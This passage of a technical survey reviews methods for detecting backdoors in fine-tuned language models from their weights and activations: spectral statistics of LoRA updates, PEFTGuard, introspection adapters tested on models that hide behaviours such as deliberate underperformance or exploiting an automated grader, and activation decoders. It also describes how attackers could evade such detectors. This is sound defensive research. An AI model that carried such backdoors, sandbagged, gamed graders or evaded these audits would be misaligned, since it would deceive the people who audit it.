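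An update of rank r works like r channels side by side. Each channel responds to one pattern in the incoming vector and adds one pattern to the outgoing vector. A channel's strength is called its singular value. A backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a fixed response, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected one strong channel to dominate a poisoned update.

If the singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, and pⱼ is σⱼ divided by their sum, the five statistics are:

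1. the largest singular value, σ₁;
2. the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and measures the update's overall size;
3. the energy concentration, E = p₁, which is the strongest channel's share of the total;
4. the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), which is high when the channels are about equally strong;
5. the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

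Suppose one update has singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another has 5, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 8. In the flat set, each share is 0.25, so E is 0.25 and H is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25, or about 1.39, the highest entropy four channels can have. In the concentrated set, the shares are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, so E rises to 0.625 and H falls to about 0.29 + 0.78 = 1.07.

The singular values of the update BA are quick to compute, even though it has millions of entries. QR factorisation gives B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ preserve lengths and R₁ and R₂ are r by r. R₁R₂ᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as BA, so only the kurtosis requires computing the full update.

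Reordering the rows or columns of the update doesn't change any of the five statistics. The sorted weights in Huster and colleagues' classifier are also unaffected by reordering. Neither contains information about which input pattern an update responds to.

The detector rescales each of the 20 numbers by its average and standard deviation across the training adapters, then fits a logistic regression. It uses a fifth of the calibration adapters to set the cut-off. If the scores of the benign and poisoned adapters in this fifth do not overlap, it places the cut-off a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned one.

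Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they trained 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and 50 of each for the test. Half of the poisoned adapters respond to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". To make them, the researchers poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The detector classified every test adapter correctly for all three models.

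No single statistic would have been enough. Averaged over the four projections, the best statistic was energy concentration for Qwen (AUC 0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The Frobenius norm was the weakest for all three models, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61.

### Limits of the perfect score

The test adapters closely resemble the calibration adapters. The poisoned ones respond to the same two triggers, and the benign ones were trained on different examples from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. The result shows that the detector recognises new adapters of familiar kinds. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. They point out that an attacker who knew about it could spread the update more evenly across channels or projections, though this might weaken the backdoor.

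The benign and poisoned adapters may differ in more than poisoning. The benchmark's breakdown lists the training datasets for the benign adapters, but only the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones. If most of the poisoned adapters were trained on one dataset, the detector could score well by recognising that dataset.

The adapters also appear to change only layer 21, which the detector reads, while ordinary adapters change many layers. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues varied the layer, a combined measure of how well the two groups separate was 0.79 at layer 21, 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the rank from 8 to 32 had much less effect.

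Fifty benign adapters per model are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of benign adapters would still flag none of the 50 about one time in 22. On a site with 100,000 benign adapters, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 1,000 false alarms.

The result for three model families came from three separate detectors, one for each family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no test of one family's detector on another family's adapters, and their measurements suggest that it would do badly. They averaged the five statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters and compared the resulting lists of five averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The average similarity was 0.322 for two adapters of the same base model and −0.154 for adapters of different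 ones.

The minus sign means little, because the researchers centred the numbers on the overall average, so a positive figure within families tends to produce a negative one between them. The gap does show that the base model affects these statistics more than poisoning does. Poisoning shifts them by a consistent amount within each family, but the direction of a difference can reverse between families.

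### A signal in the size of the update

Lelle found a different signature in adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for prompt injections, which are texts meant to override a model's instructions. The poisoned adapters were trained on the same 546 clean examples as the clean adapters, plus 15 to 24 poisoned examples, so the comparison is better controlled.

For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of the update, adjusted for matrix size, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. In units of 10⁻⁴, the standard deviation was between 1.024 and 1.052 for the 4 clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the 30 poisoned ones, which gives an AUC of 1.0.

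The norm-based measure was therefore the best one here, although norms were the weakest statistic for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Most measures of concentration did little better than chance, and Lelle rejects the idea that a backdoor occupies a few dominant channels. That conclusion seems too strong, because the average entropy of the MLP updates had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the idea predicts. The two studies may disagree about norms partly because they examined different matrices. Poisoning enlarged the MLP updates by about 2% to 3% but the attention updates by only 0.4% to 1.4%, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention.

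The signal nearly disappeared when Lelle repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC fell from 1.0 to about 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. Some of the poisoned adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples and barely had a backdoor. They don't explain the failure, because the adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples responded to the trigger 96% of the time and still had the same average on the main statistic as the clean ones.

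The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, explains most of the change. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the small model, but by a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one, where differences between seeds hid the shift.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence, because there were only three adapters of each kind. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate groups this small perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

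### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) gives a classifier the full updates instead of summary statistics. It stacks the updates to the query and value projections of every layer, which for Llama-2-7B makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer shrinks the stack, and a small network then labels the adapter benign or poisoned.

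They also built a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several attacks, tasks and base models. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time when it had trained on the same kind of attack and base model. With only 100 training adapters for one instruction-following task, it reached 97% accuracy. The query-based detector MNTD scored 51% on that task.

Sun and colleagues tested the classifier on attacks that were not in its training data. The triggers were an inserted sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, with the AUC in brackets, after training on each kind of trigger alone.

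| Trained on | Inserted sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98% (1.00) | 54% (0.85) | 54% (0.89) | 64% (0.97) |
| Rare word | 50% (0.67) | 100% (1.00) | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.66) |
| Sentence structure | 61% (0.85) | 57% (0.83) | 99% (1.00) | 95% (0.99) |
| Biblical style | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.80) | 50% (0.85) | 100% (1.00) |

The classifier reached a usable accuracy in only one of the 12 transfers to an unfamiliar trigger. Its AUCs were much better than its accuracies, so it often ranked the adapters fairly well but used a cut-off that no longer suited them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got their perfect score on familiar triggers, which are easier, and PEFTGuard also scored close to 100% on those.

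More varied training data helped a lot. Sun and colleagues trained on three of the attacks, added a training objective that groups adapters with the same label, and averaged the weights of three classifiers. This gave 90% to 95% accuracy on the fourth attack.

A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA but 50% accurate on another, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC on AdaLoRA was exactly 0, so its scores separated the two groups completely but in reverse order. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate.

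Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains a copy of the classifier and adjusts a poisoned adapter until it passes. In one such attack, every poisoned adapter got past the detector, accuracy on normal inputs was 97%, and the backdoor still worked 46% of the time on average. These figures are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that attackers must give up too much performance to evade detection.

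PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of the base model change. Sun and colleagues shrank the updates of different models to a common size and trained one classifier on them. They report that it worked well, but leave open how well it works on unfamiliar base models.

### Describing an update in words

A detector that labels an adapter as poisoned does not show what the backdoor does. Goel and colleagues set a harder task, in which the reader is given a base model and a fine-tuned version and must answer a question, in words, about how they differ.

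The researchers use the target model itself as the reader, with a second adapter added. If W is a layer's original weight matrix, BA is the update to be described and B′A′ is the reading adapter, the layer uses W + BA + B′A′. The researchers then ask this combined model about its own training. They don't need to encode the update as input, since it acts directly on the computation that produces the answer.

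The first experiment proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, and have a language model answer 270 varied questions with references to that topic.
2. Train a rank-1 adapter to give these answers when a message starts with a particular code, and to behave like the base model otherwise.
3. Do the same for 4,660 topics, each with its own adapter and a random three-digit code.
4. Train one reading adapter on all of them. For each target, hold BA fixed and adjust B′A′ to raise the probability of the correct topic after the question "What topic were you trained on?"

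In the last step, training minimises the average of −log P(y | q) over the training models, where q is the question, y is the correct answer and P(y | q) is the probability that the combined model assigns to that answer. The reading adapter is the same for every target, so it has to learn a general way of turning an update into a description.

Goel and colleagues tested the reading adapter on 100 adapters with new topics. A language model graded each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the true topic). On Qwen3-4B, the reading adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model directly, without the reading adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. When the secret trigger code was put in front of those questions, guessing scored 4.73, about the same as the reading adapter, which was not given the code.

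It needed many training adapters to do so. The average score rose from 3.24 with 72 adapters to 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165, but adding more did not improve it further.

The reader also worked on some unfamiliar targets. It still scored about 4.6 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, and it scored at least 4.5 on adapters of rank 2 to 64. When the researchers fine-tuned all the target's weights instead of an adapter, the score stayed at 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but dropped to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

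The topic reader did poorly on another kind of behaviour. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each target model on 100 news stories about one event and trained a reading adapter to produce the headline. With Qwen3-4B, this news reader scored 4.22 on new events. But the topic reader scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news reader scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than asking the models directly. The results for Gemma3-4B were just as poor. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the small and uniform training sets.

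The reader could not identify triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the secret code, and it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest, partly as speculation, that a model can more easily produce a variant of its hidden behaviour than work backwards to the input that triggers it. Khilar, however, recovered trigger tokens from the weights of small language models, so the weights can hold this information in a readable form.

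It is also unclear whether the reading adapter interprets the weights or the changes the update makes to the model's activations. Goel and colleagues leave the question open.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a much wider range of behaviours. They built 682 fine-tuned versions of their main target, Llama-3.3-70B, in eight categories, including backdoors, odd habits, harmful roles and deliberate underperformance. They trained the adapter for their main test on six of these categories. After the first round of training, they had a language model grade the adapter's answers on further models, and trained the adapter to give accurate descriptions rather than invented ones.

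The introspection adapter was tested on the 56 AuditBench models, each of which hides one of 14 behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with the help of one tool and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the tools that use a model's internals, which include Activation Oracles. None of the models belonged to the categories used to train the adapter, so this is a clear advance on the earlier failure to generalise.

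Shenoy and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the larger model. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion, although this measurement used new behaviours from familiar categories. Without the adapter, the share was below 10% at every size.

The descriptions are often incomplete. Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to a model that had learned 52 habits for exploiting flaws in an automated grader. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the goal of pleasing the grader. For nine models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher, the adapter's list of five guesses included the willingness to comply 57.8% of the time, but the descriptions never mentioned the cipher.

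It also makes false reports. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that do this, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that do not, so a single answer is weak evidence.

The method has trouble with behaviour that was in the base model from the start. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours, both when they were added after the adapter was trained and when they were present throughout. The adapter reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added later, but in only 8% and 10% when they were present from the start.

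*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this approach direct-label training because every question about a fine-tuned model used for training comes with the desired answer. Someone must therefore know what fine-tuning did to each model before the reading adapter can learn from it. The labels are also specific to one base model, so a different base model needs its own fine-tuned versions and its own reading adapter.

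## Weight readers that accept more than one architecture

Most of the weight readers described so far work on a single architecture. The network in the introduction has two hidden units and six weights, so a linear classifier for such networks has six coefficients. Adding a third hidden unit makes nine weights, and the classifier has no coefficients for the extra three. Padding the shorter lists with zeros would make the lengths equal, but the seventh number would belong to the third unit in one network and to the padding, or to the next layer, in another.

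Researchers have mostly tested the alternatives by having them predict a model's accuracy or training data. Labels for both are plentiful because anyone who trains a model can record them. Trojans are harder to detect, and few of these results concern them directly.

### Layers that ignore the order of hidden units

In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, Navon and colleagues built permutation symmetry into the reader's own layers, and Zhou and colleagues published similar layers in the same year. The trick is to reuse the same coefficients for every hidden unit. In the simplest case, the layer receives one number xᵢ per unit and computes

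yᵢ = a·xᵢ + b·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

with only two trained coefficients, a and b. If a is 2, b is 1 and the inputs are −1 and 4, the results are 1 and 11. Swapping the units swaps the results, and a final step that adds them up gives 12 in either order.

Navon and colleagues' layers work much better than training the reader on shuffled copies. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) reports results from a test that Navon and colleagues devised. The target models imitate curves of the form a·sin(bx), and a linear model predicts a and b from the reader's summary of the weights. The mean squared error was 7.39 for a plain network, 5.65 for one trained on shuffled copies and 1.39 for Navon and colleagues' layers.

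Reordering the units of a layer reorders the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next, and designers must work out which of the reader's coefficients to share for each new architecture. According to Lim and colleagues, the resulting readers cannot process attention layers, normalisation layers or networks of different sizes.

### Networks as graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Lim and colleagues turn each hidden unit of the target into a node and each weight into an edge, as do Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024) in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*. In the two-unit network, an edge with the value 2 runs from the input to unit A, and an edge with the value 3 runs from unit A to the output. The reader is a graph neural network, which repeats two steps:

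1. Each node i updates its vector vᵢ using the nodes connected to it: vᵢ ← F(vᵢ, Σⱼ G(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)).
2. Each edge updates its vector eᵢⱼ using the nodes at its ends: eᵢⱼ ← H(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ).

F, G and H are small trained networks, and the reader uses the same three everywhere in the graph. After several rounds, Lim and colleagues average the vectors of all the edges and predict the property from the average. Sums and averages don't depend on order, so reordering the hidden units cannot change the answer. A third hidden unit adds a node and its edges, which the reader processes with the same parameters. Rescaling a unit's weights can still change the answer.

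Convolutional layers apply the same few weights across an image, so a graph with an edge for every use of a weight would be enormous. Both groups avoid this by making each channel a single node. Lim and colleagues also define graphs for attention layers and test them on small image transformers.

The graph has to include some facts about the target that its weights do not contain. Kofinas and colleagues collected 117,241 saved states of 2,800 convolutional networks, which varied in their number of layers, kernel sizes, connections and activation functions (the function each unit applies to its total input, such as max(0, x)). Readers had to predict the accuracy of each saved state. They scored the predictions by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

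On targets with a mixture of architectures, the best graph reader had a τ of 0.817, compared with 0.719 for a network given statistics of each layer's weights. When all the targets shared one architecture, the two scored 0.935 and 0.915, so the graph helped mainly when architectures were mixed. Removing the information about activation functions lowered the best reader's τ from 0.817 to 0.728. These scores show that one reader can handle many architectures at once, but not that it can handle an architecture absent from its training.

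### Targets wider than any in training

Lim and colleagues tested the stronger claim only for changes in the width of the hidden layers. They trained about 30,000 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A second collection of about the same size also included residual networks, image transformers and two other types. In the ordinary test, the reader learned from a random half, approximately, of a collection. In the harder test, it learned only from networks with narrow hidden layers and had to predict the accuracy of strictly wider ones.

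The table gives Kendall's τ. The list reader slides a small filter along the full list of weights, so it accepts any length but ignores the symmetry. The set reader treats the weights as an unordered collection. This discards information about which weights belong to the same unit, as sorting them would.

| Reader | Convolutional, random split | Convolutional, wider targets | Mixed types, random split | Mixed types, wider targets |
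|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph reader | 0.915 | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.780 |
| List reader | 0.876 | 0.760 | 0.883 | 0.566 |
| Set reader | 0.697 | 0.683 | 0.559 | 0.380 |

The graph reader's score fell the least among the mixed types and was the highest in every column. For convolutional targets, the new widths lowered its score less than a shortage of training examples did. Its τ was 0.797 when Lim and colleagues kept the random split but cut the training set to a tenth, about 1,500 networks.

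The predicted accuracies got worse by more than the ranking did. Lim and colleagues also report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. On the mixed types, the graph reader's R² fell from 0.975 to 0.768. The list reader's R² on convolutional networks fell from 0.948 to 0.387, although it still ranked 88% of the pairs correctly. PEFTGuard had the same problem with unfamiliar triggers.

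These targets had between 970 and 87,658 weights, and all classified images into the same ten categories. Lim and colleagues have not tried graph readers on models with billions of weights. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the target has more layers than any training example, or a type of layer the reader has never processed.

In a related experiment, Kofinas and colleagues changed the width and the task together. Their network takes in another network's gradients and trains it by proposing changes to its weights, so it is not a reader in the usual sense. They trained a graph version and a transformer version on a small clothing classifier, then used each to train a network twice as wide on CIFAR-10. The transformer version was slightly better on clothing, with 86.5% accuracy against 85.9%. The ranking reversed on the wider network, where the graph version reached 64.4%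 and the transformer version 60.8%. Adam, a standard hand-designed method, reached 54.8%. A single pair of tasks is weak evidence that such reversals are common on unfamiliar networks.

### Probing a whole network

Another kind of reader, such as MNTD, learns a set of inputs, called probes, and classifies the target network's responses to them. It accepts any architecture with the same kind of input and output. MNTD still worked fairly well on image architectures it wasn't trained on. Finding trojans in those is closer to what a defender needs to do than predicting the accuracy of wider networks.

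ProbeGen (Kahana and colleagues, 2025) uses only the target's final outputs and trains another network to produce the probes. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) presents HiddenProbe, a reader that also records the activations of every hidden layer. On Kofinas and colleagues' mixed collection, HiddenProbe had a τ of 0.940, ProbeGen 0.932, and the best graph reader in the comparison 0.885. On a collection with a single architecture, the figures were 0.965, 0.957 and 0.938, in the same order. Probing therefore had a larger advantage over graph readers when the architectures varied.

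The advantage was smaller on transformers. For models trained to sort news articles by topic, HiddenProbe scored 0.916, a weight reader designed for transformers 0.914, and ProbeGen 0.885. Sarangi and colleagues took many of the scores for the other methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods.

### Probing a single matrix

For larger models, Horwitz and colleagues (2025) introduced ProbeX, which probes one weight matrix from one layer. Let X be that matrix, with m rows and n columns, and let U be a matrix whose r columns are the probes, each a list of n trained numbers. The reader computes S = XU and passes S to a classifier. Suppose the rows of X are (2, −1, 0) and (1, 3, −2), and the probes are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying each row by each probe gives

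S = [2, −1; −1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows.

If the first row of X were (3, 0, −1), S would be the same, because the difference between the two versions of the row, (1, 1, −1), has a dot product of zero with both probes. Whenever there are fewer probes than columns, some changes to a row leave S the same. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) uses 128 probes, which leaves 640 dimensions of every row unmeasured in a matrix with 768 columns.

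Their reader, MVProbe, addresses this by multiplying by the matrix a second time. XᵀXU depends on how the columns of X relate to each other, and for the first probe it gives (3, −5, 2) with the original matrix and (5, −3, 0) with the altered one. MVProbe combines four views, XU, XᵀV, XXᵀW and XᵀXZ, where U, V, W and Z are separate sets of probes. It rescales the responses in each view to a common size before classifying them, since the views with two factors of X could otherwise outweigh the others. Computing XᵀXZ as Xᵀ(XZ) avoids building the large matrix XᵀX, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to m × n × r.

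Heo and colleagues tested MVProbe on the Model Jungle, a collection of image models that Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned from four published models. Each model was trained on 50 classes chosen randomly from 100, and the weight reader has to predict which 50, so random guessing is right half the time. For models based on ResNet, MVProbe was right 92.2% of the time and ProbeX 81.6%.

The extra views explain only part of that gain. MVProbe restricted to XU, the view that ProbeX uses, still scored 90.4% on ResNet. The rescaling may account for some of the rest, since it added 4.1 points on average across ResNet's layers. On the other three kinds of model, MVProbe with only XU beat ProbeX by less than two points, and using all four views added another three or four.

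Probing one matrix makes the reader depend on the architecture again. A probe must have as many entries as the matrix has columns, and MVProbe's classifier takes a fixed number of responses. Heo and colleagues trained a separate reader for each of the four starting models, so their scores measure how well each reader handles new models with the architecture it was trained on.

### Subtracting a reference model

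In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept MVProbe's design but subtracted a reference matrix from the weights before probing them. The table shows the percentage of classes that each version identified correctly in the Model Jungle. ViT, MAE and DINO are image transformers that have the same architecture but were originally trained in different ways.

| Subtracted from the weights | ResNet | ViT | MAE | DINO |
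|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MVProbe) | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| A random matrix | 91.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| The original model | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| The average of the fine-tuned models | 95.4 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
| A trained reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

The improvement is puzzling because the reader could learn the same effect by itself. If R is the reference, (X − R)U equals XU − RU, and RU is the same for every model, so the subtraction only shifts the responses by a constant. Shin and colleagues tried adding a trainable constant to the responses instead. With the constant starting at zero, the reader scored 91.1% on ResNet, no better than MVProbe. A trained reference that started as a random matrix did even worse, at 89.3%. The starting point evidently affects the result of training, even when the reader could represent the better solution from the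 beginning.

An auditor may not have the original model. Shin and colleagues found that the average of its fine-tuned versions is almost as good a starting point for the trained reference, provided that the auditor knows which models share an original. Fine-tuned models, like LoRA adapters, tend to resemble others from the same source, and a standard clustering method sorted 2,988 of the transformers into their three families without error. Replacing 5% of a family's training models with the most similar models from outside the family lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points, so grouping mistakes would matter.

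Shin and colleagues also trained one classifier for all four families. Each family kept its own probes, and the responses went to the shared classifier, which holds most of the parameters. On raw weights, sharing lowered the average accuracy from 85.8% to 82.9%. With trained references, sharing lowered it from 89.1% to 87.6% and cut the whole reader from 139 million parameters to 39 million. These results are some evidence that displacements from different starting models have a common form. All four families were in the training data and a fifth would need its own probes, so the experiment doesn't test the reader on an unseen architecture.

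### Matching models with datasets

*WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) places models and datasets in one shared space, whereas the readers above choose from a fixed list of classes or predict a number. One network cuts a model's weights into pieces and turns each piece into a vector, and another turns a sample of a dataset into a vector of the same length. Training raises the similarity between a model's vectors and the vector of the dataset it was trained on, relative to the other datasets in the batch. The dataset a model was trained on serves as its label, so models don't need to be labeled separately.

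Someone with a few examples from a dataset can then look for the models trained on the most similar data, even if the dataset is not on any list. Asefaw and colleagues are mainly interested in the reverse, generating a new model's weights from a sample of data. They intend the method for a known family of architectures, so it expands the questions a weight reader can be used to answer but not the range of architectures it can read.

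### What a finite set of probes can determine

A probing reader receives the target's responses to perhaps a hundred inputs, and two networks might give the same responses to all of them but differ on other inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for many architectures, using enough probes rules this out. Suppose an architecture has q adjustable weights and its output is an analytic function of the weights and the input, which means that near every point a power series gives its exact value. Then for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, if two networks of that architecture give identical outputs on all the probes, they give identical outputs on every input.

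A finite number of points can be enough to determine a function. For example, a straight line ax + b has two adjustable numbers and is determined by two points, although the general formula allows for five. Analytic functions are similarly constrained, because their values in one small region determine their values everywhere else. The theorem covers networks whose units use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid.

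Recording hidden activations sharply reduces the number of probes needed. If the activation function also has an inverse and is not a polynomial, one probe more than the width of the widest layer is enough for almost all settings of the weights. Each layer's inputs and outputs are then known, so its weights can be found by solving linear equations. For a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 10 outputs, which has 5,514 weights, the general theorem requires 11,029 probes and the version with hidden activations requires 65. Sarangi and colleagues prove a similar result for stacks of attention layers that omit the MLPs and normalisation found in real transformers.

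No finite number of probes is enough for networks that use max(0, x), also known as ReLU. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

max(0, x − 0.42) − 2·max(0, x − 0.45) + max(0, x − 0.48)

is zero at every probe but rises to a peak at 0.45, and multiplying it by a large number makes the peak as high as one likes. A backdoor has much the same form, since it changes the output in a small region that ordinary inputs miss. Sarangi and colleagues do show that, with enough random probes, a ReLU network that matches the target on all of them is probably close to it on average. An average over ordinary inputs can still hide a rare trigger. The cryptographic proofs that Khilar cites set a further limit, because they show that an attacker can make some backdoors infeasible to detect.

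Sarangi and colleagues derive a second theorem, about readers, from the first. If the weights and inputs stay within fixed bounds, then for any property that varies continuously with the target's function and any margin of error, some set of 2q + 1 probes and some MLP predict the property within that margin. A yes-or-no label such as "contains a trojan" meets the continuity condition only if a gap separates the clean models from the poisoned ones.

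The second theorem establishes that a suitable reader exists, but not how many labelled models it takes to find one. The required MLP may be very large, and training may settle on a worse one, as it did when Shin and colleagues' trainable constant started at zero. The theorem also requires an impractical number of probes, about 14 billion for a model with 7 billion weights. Their outputs would have to be exact, because two networks can differ by less than a computer's rounding error. HiddenProbe and ProbeGen were tested with only 16 to 256 probes, so the theorem does not explain why they work as well as they do. It also gives a defender with a dozen labelled language models no reason to expect that a reader trained on them will be accurate.

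## How activation decoders are built

A weight reader gets one training example from each labelled model, while an activation reader gets a new example every time its target model processes some text, so a single target can supply a million. These examples are hard to label because nobody can look at a vector of several thousand numbers and write down what it means. The designers of activation decoders therefore have to get labels some other way.

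### Asking a model about its own activations

The earliest methods need no labels because they involve no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take an activation from one run of a language model, copy it into a second run on a different prompt, and let the model continue from there. Researchers call this kind of copying patching. For example:

1. Run the model on "Alexander the Great" and save the residual-stream vector at the last token, "Great", after some layer.
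2. Run the model again on a prompt that asks for a description of X.
3. At a chosen layer of the second run, overwrite the vector at X with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish the run and write its description.

The second prompt doesn't mention Alexander, so any information about him has to come from the saved vector. Vectors from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. Apparently, the vector at first represents little more than the word "Great", and attention then adds the rest of the name from the earlier tokens.

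Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. They write a prompt with a placeholder followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message", and overwrite the placeholder with the activation. In most of their experiments, on Llama-2-70B-Chat, they used five consecutive placeholders and overwrote all five with the same vector at layer 3.

A vector from the middle of the network is inserted near the beginning, where the model normally has quite different vectors, so it is not obvious that this should work. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layers, which all add to one residual stream, may represent information in a common way, so that a vector is still usable at a different depth. The model also doesn't need to learn the task, because it can already repeat or summarise a message in its prompt.

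Chen and colleagues tested the method on short descriptions of events in a text-based game. They patched in the activation for an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states of that object. The model chose correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. This is about as good as a linear classifier trained on 100 labelled examples. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared patching with trained classifiers on 12 tasks about facts and common sense, and found patching clearly better on six and about equal on five.

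A fluent answer can contain more than the activation did, because the model keeps computing after the patch. If the answer is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held only "Mount Everest", and the model may have added the rest from general knowledge. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of the answer:

relevance = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words, no activation)

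Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it. Its relevance is the difference, 0.89, so the word depends on the activation. Once the model has written "Mount Everest is a popular", the next word "tourist" might have a probability of 0.50 with or without the activation. Its relevance would then be 0, and the word would provide no information about the activation.

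### LatentQA: questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt argue in *LatentQA* (2026, first released in 2024) that patching is brittle because a model has never received its own mid-layer activations as input. They therefore fine-tune the decoder to handle these activations. The training data must pair activations with questions whose answers are known, so they give the target model an instruction. If the instruction is to act like a pirate, a correct answer to "What is the model's goal?" is "To sail the Seven Seas."

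The training procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes several thousand instructions for each of three types. Some assign a goal, some assign a persona, and some supply information.
2. It expands each instruction into a dialogue with a user message, such as "What color is the sky?", and a reply in keeping with the instruction.
3. It writes questions and answers about the dialogue. Some ask for the instruction itself and others for what follows from it.
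4. The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processes the dialogue, and a program saves its activations at layer 15, near the middle.
5. The decoder, a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter, receives these activations in place of the first tokens of its prompt, followed by the question. Training adjusts the adapter to raise the probability of the written answer.

Step 5 maximises the average of log P(a | A, q) over the 16,732 examples, where A is the activations, q is the question and a is the answer. Of these examples, 4,670 concern goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 supplied information.

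An activation from the word "pirate" in the instruction still largely represents that word, so the decoder could answer simply by copying it. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore provide only the activations of the user's message. The task is still possible because the target's attention steps have carried information from the instruction to the later tokens. Other examples use activations from the instruction alone, or from the user's message together with the reply. In early experiments without such precautions, the decoder often failed on new cases.

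Training made a large difference. Pan and colleagues tested how well several methods could extract a related fact, such as a person's sport, from the activations of a phrase such as "LeBron James". Averaged over six kinds of fact, the trained decoder answered correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 38% for linear classifiers and 32% for Patchscopes. They took the linear classifier figures from the Patchscopes paper rather than rerunning them, so that comparison is less direct than the one with Patchscopes. The decoder is also a language model that can name LeBron James's sport from his name alone, so it may only have to recover the name from the activations.

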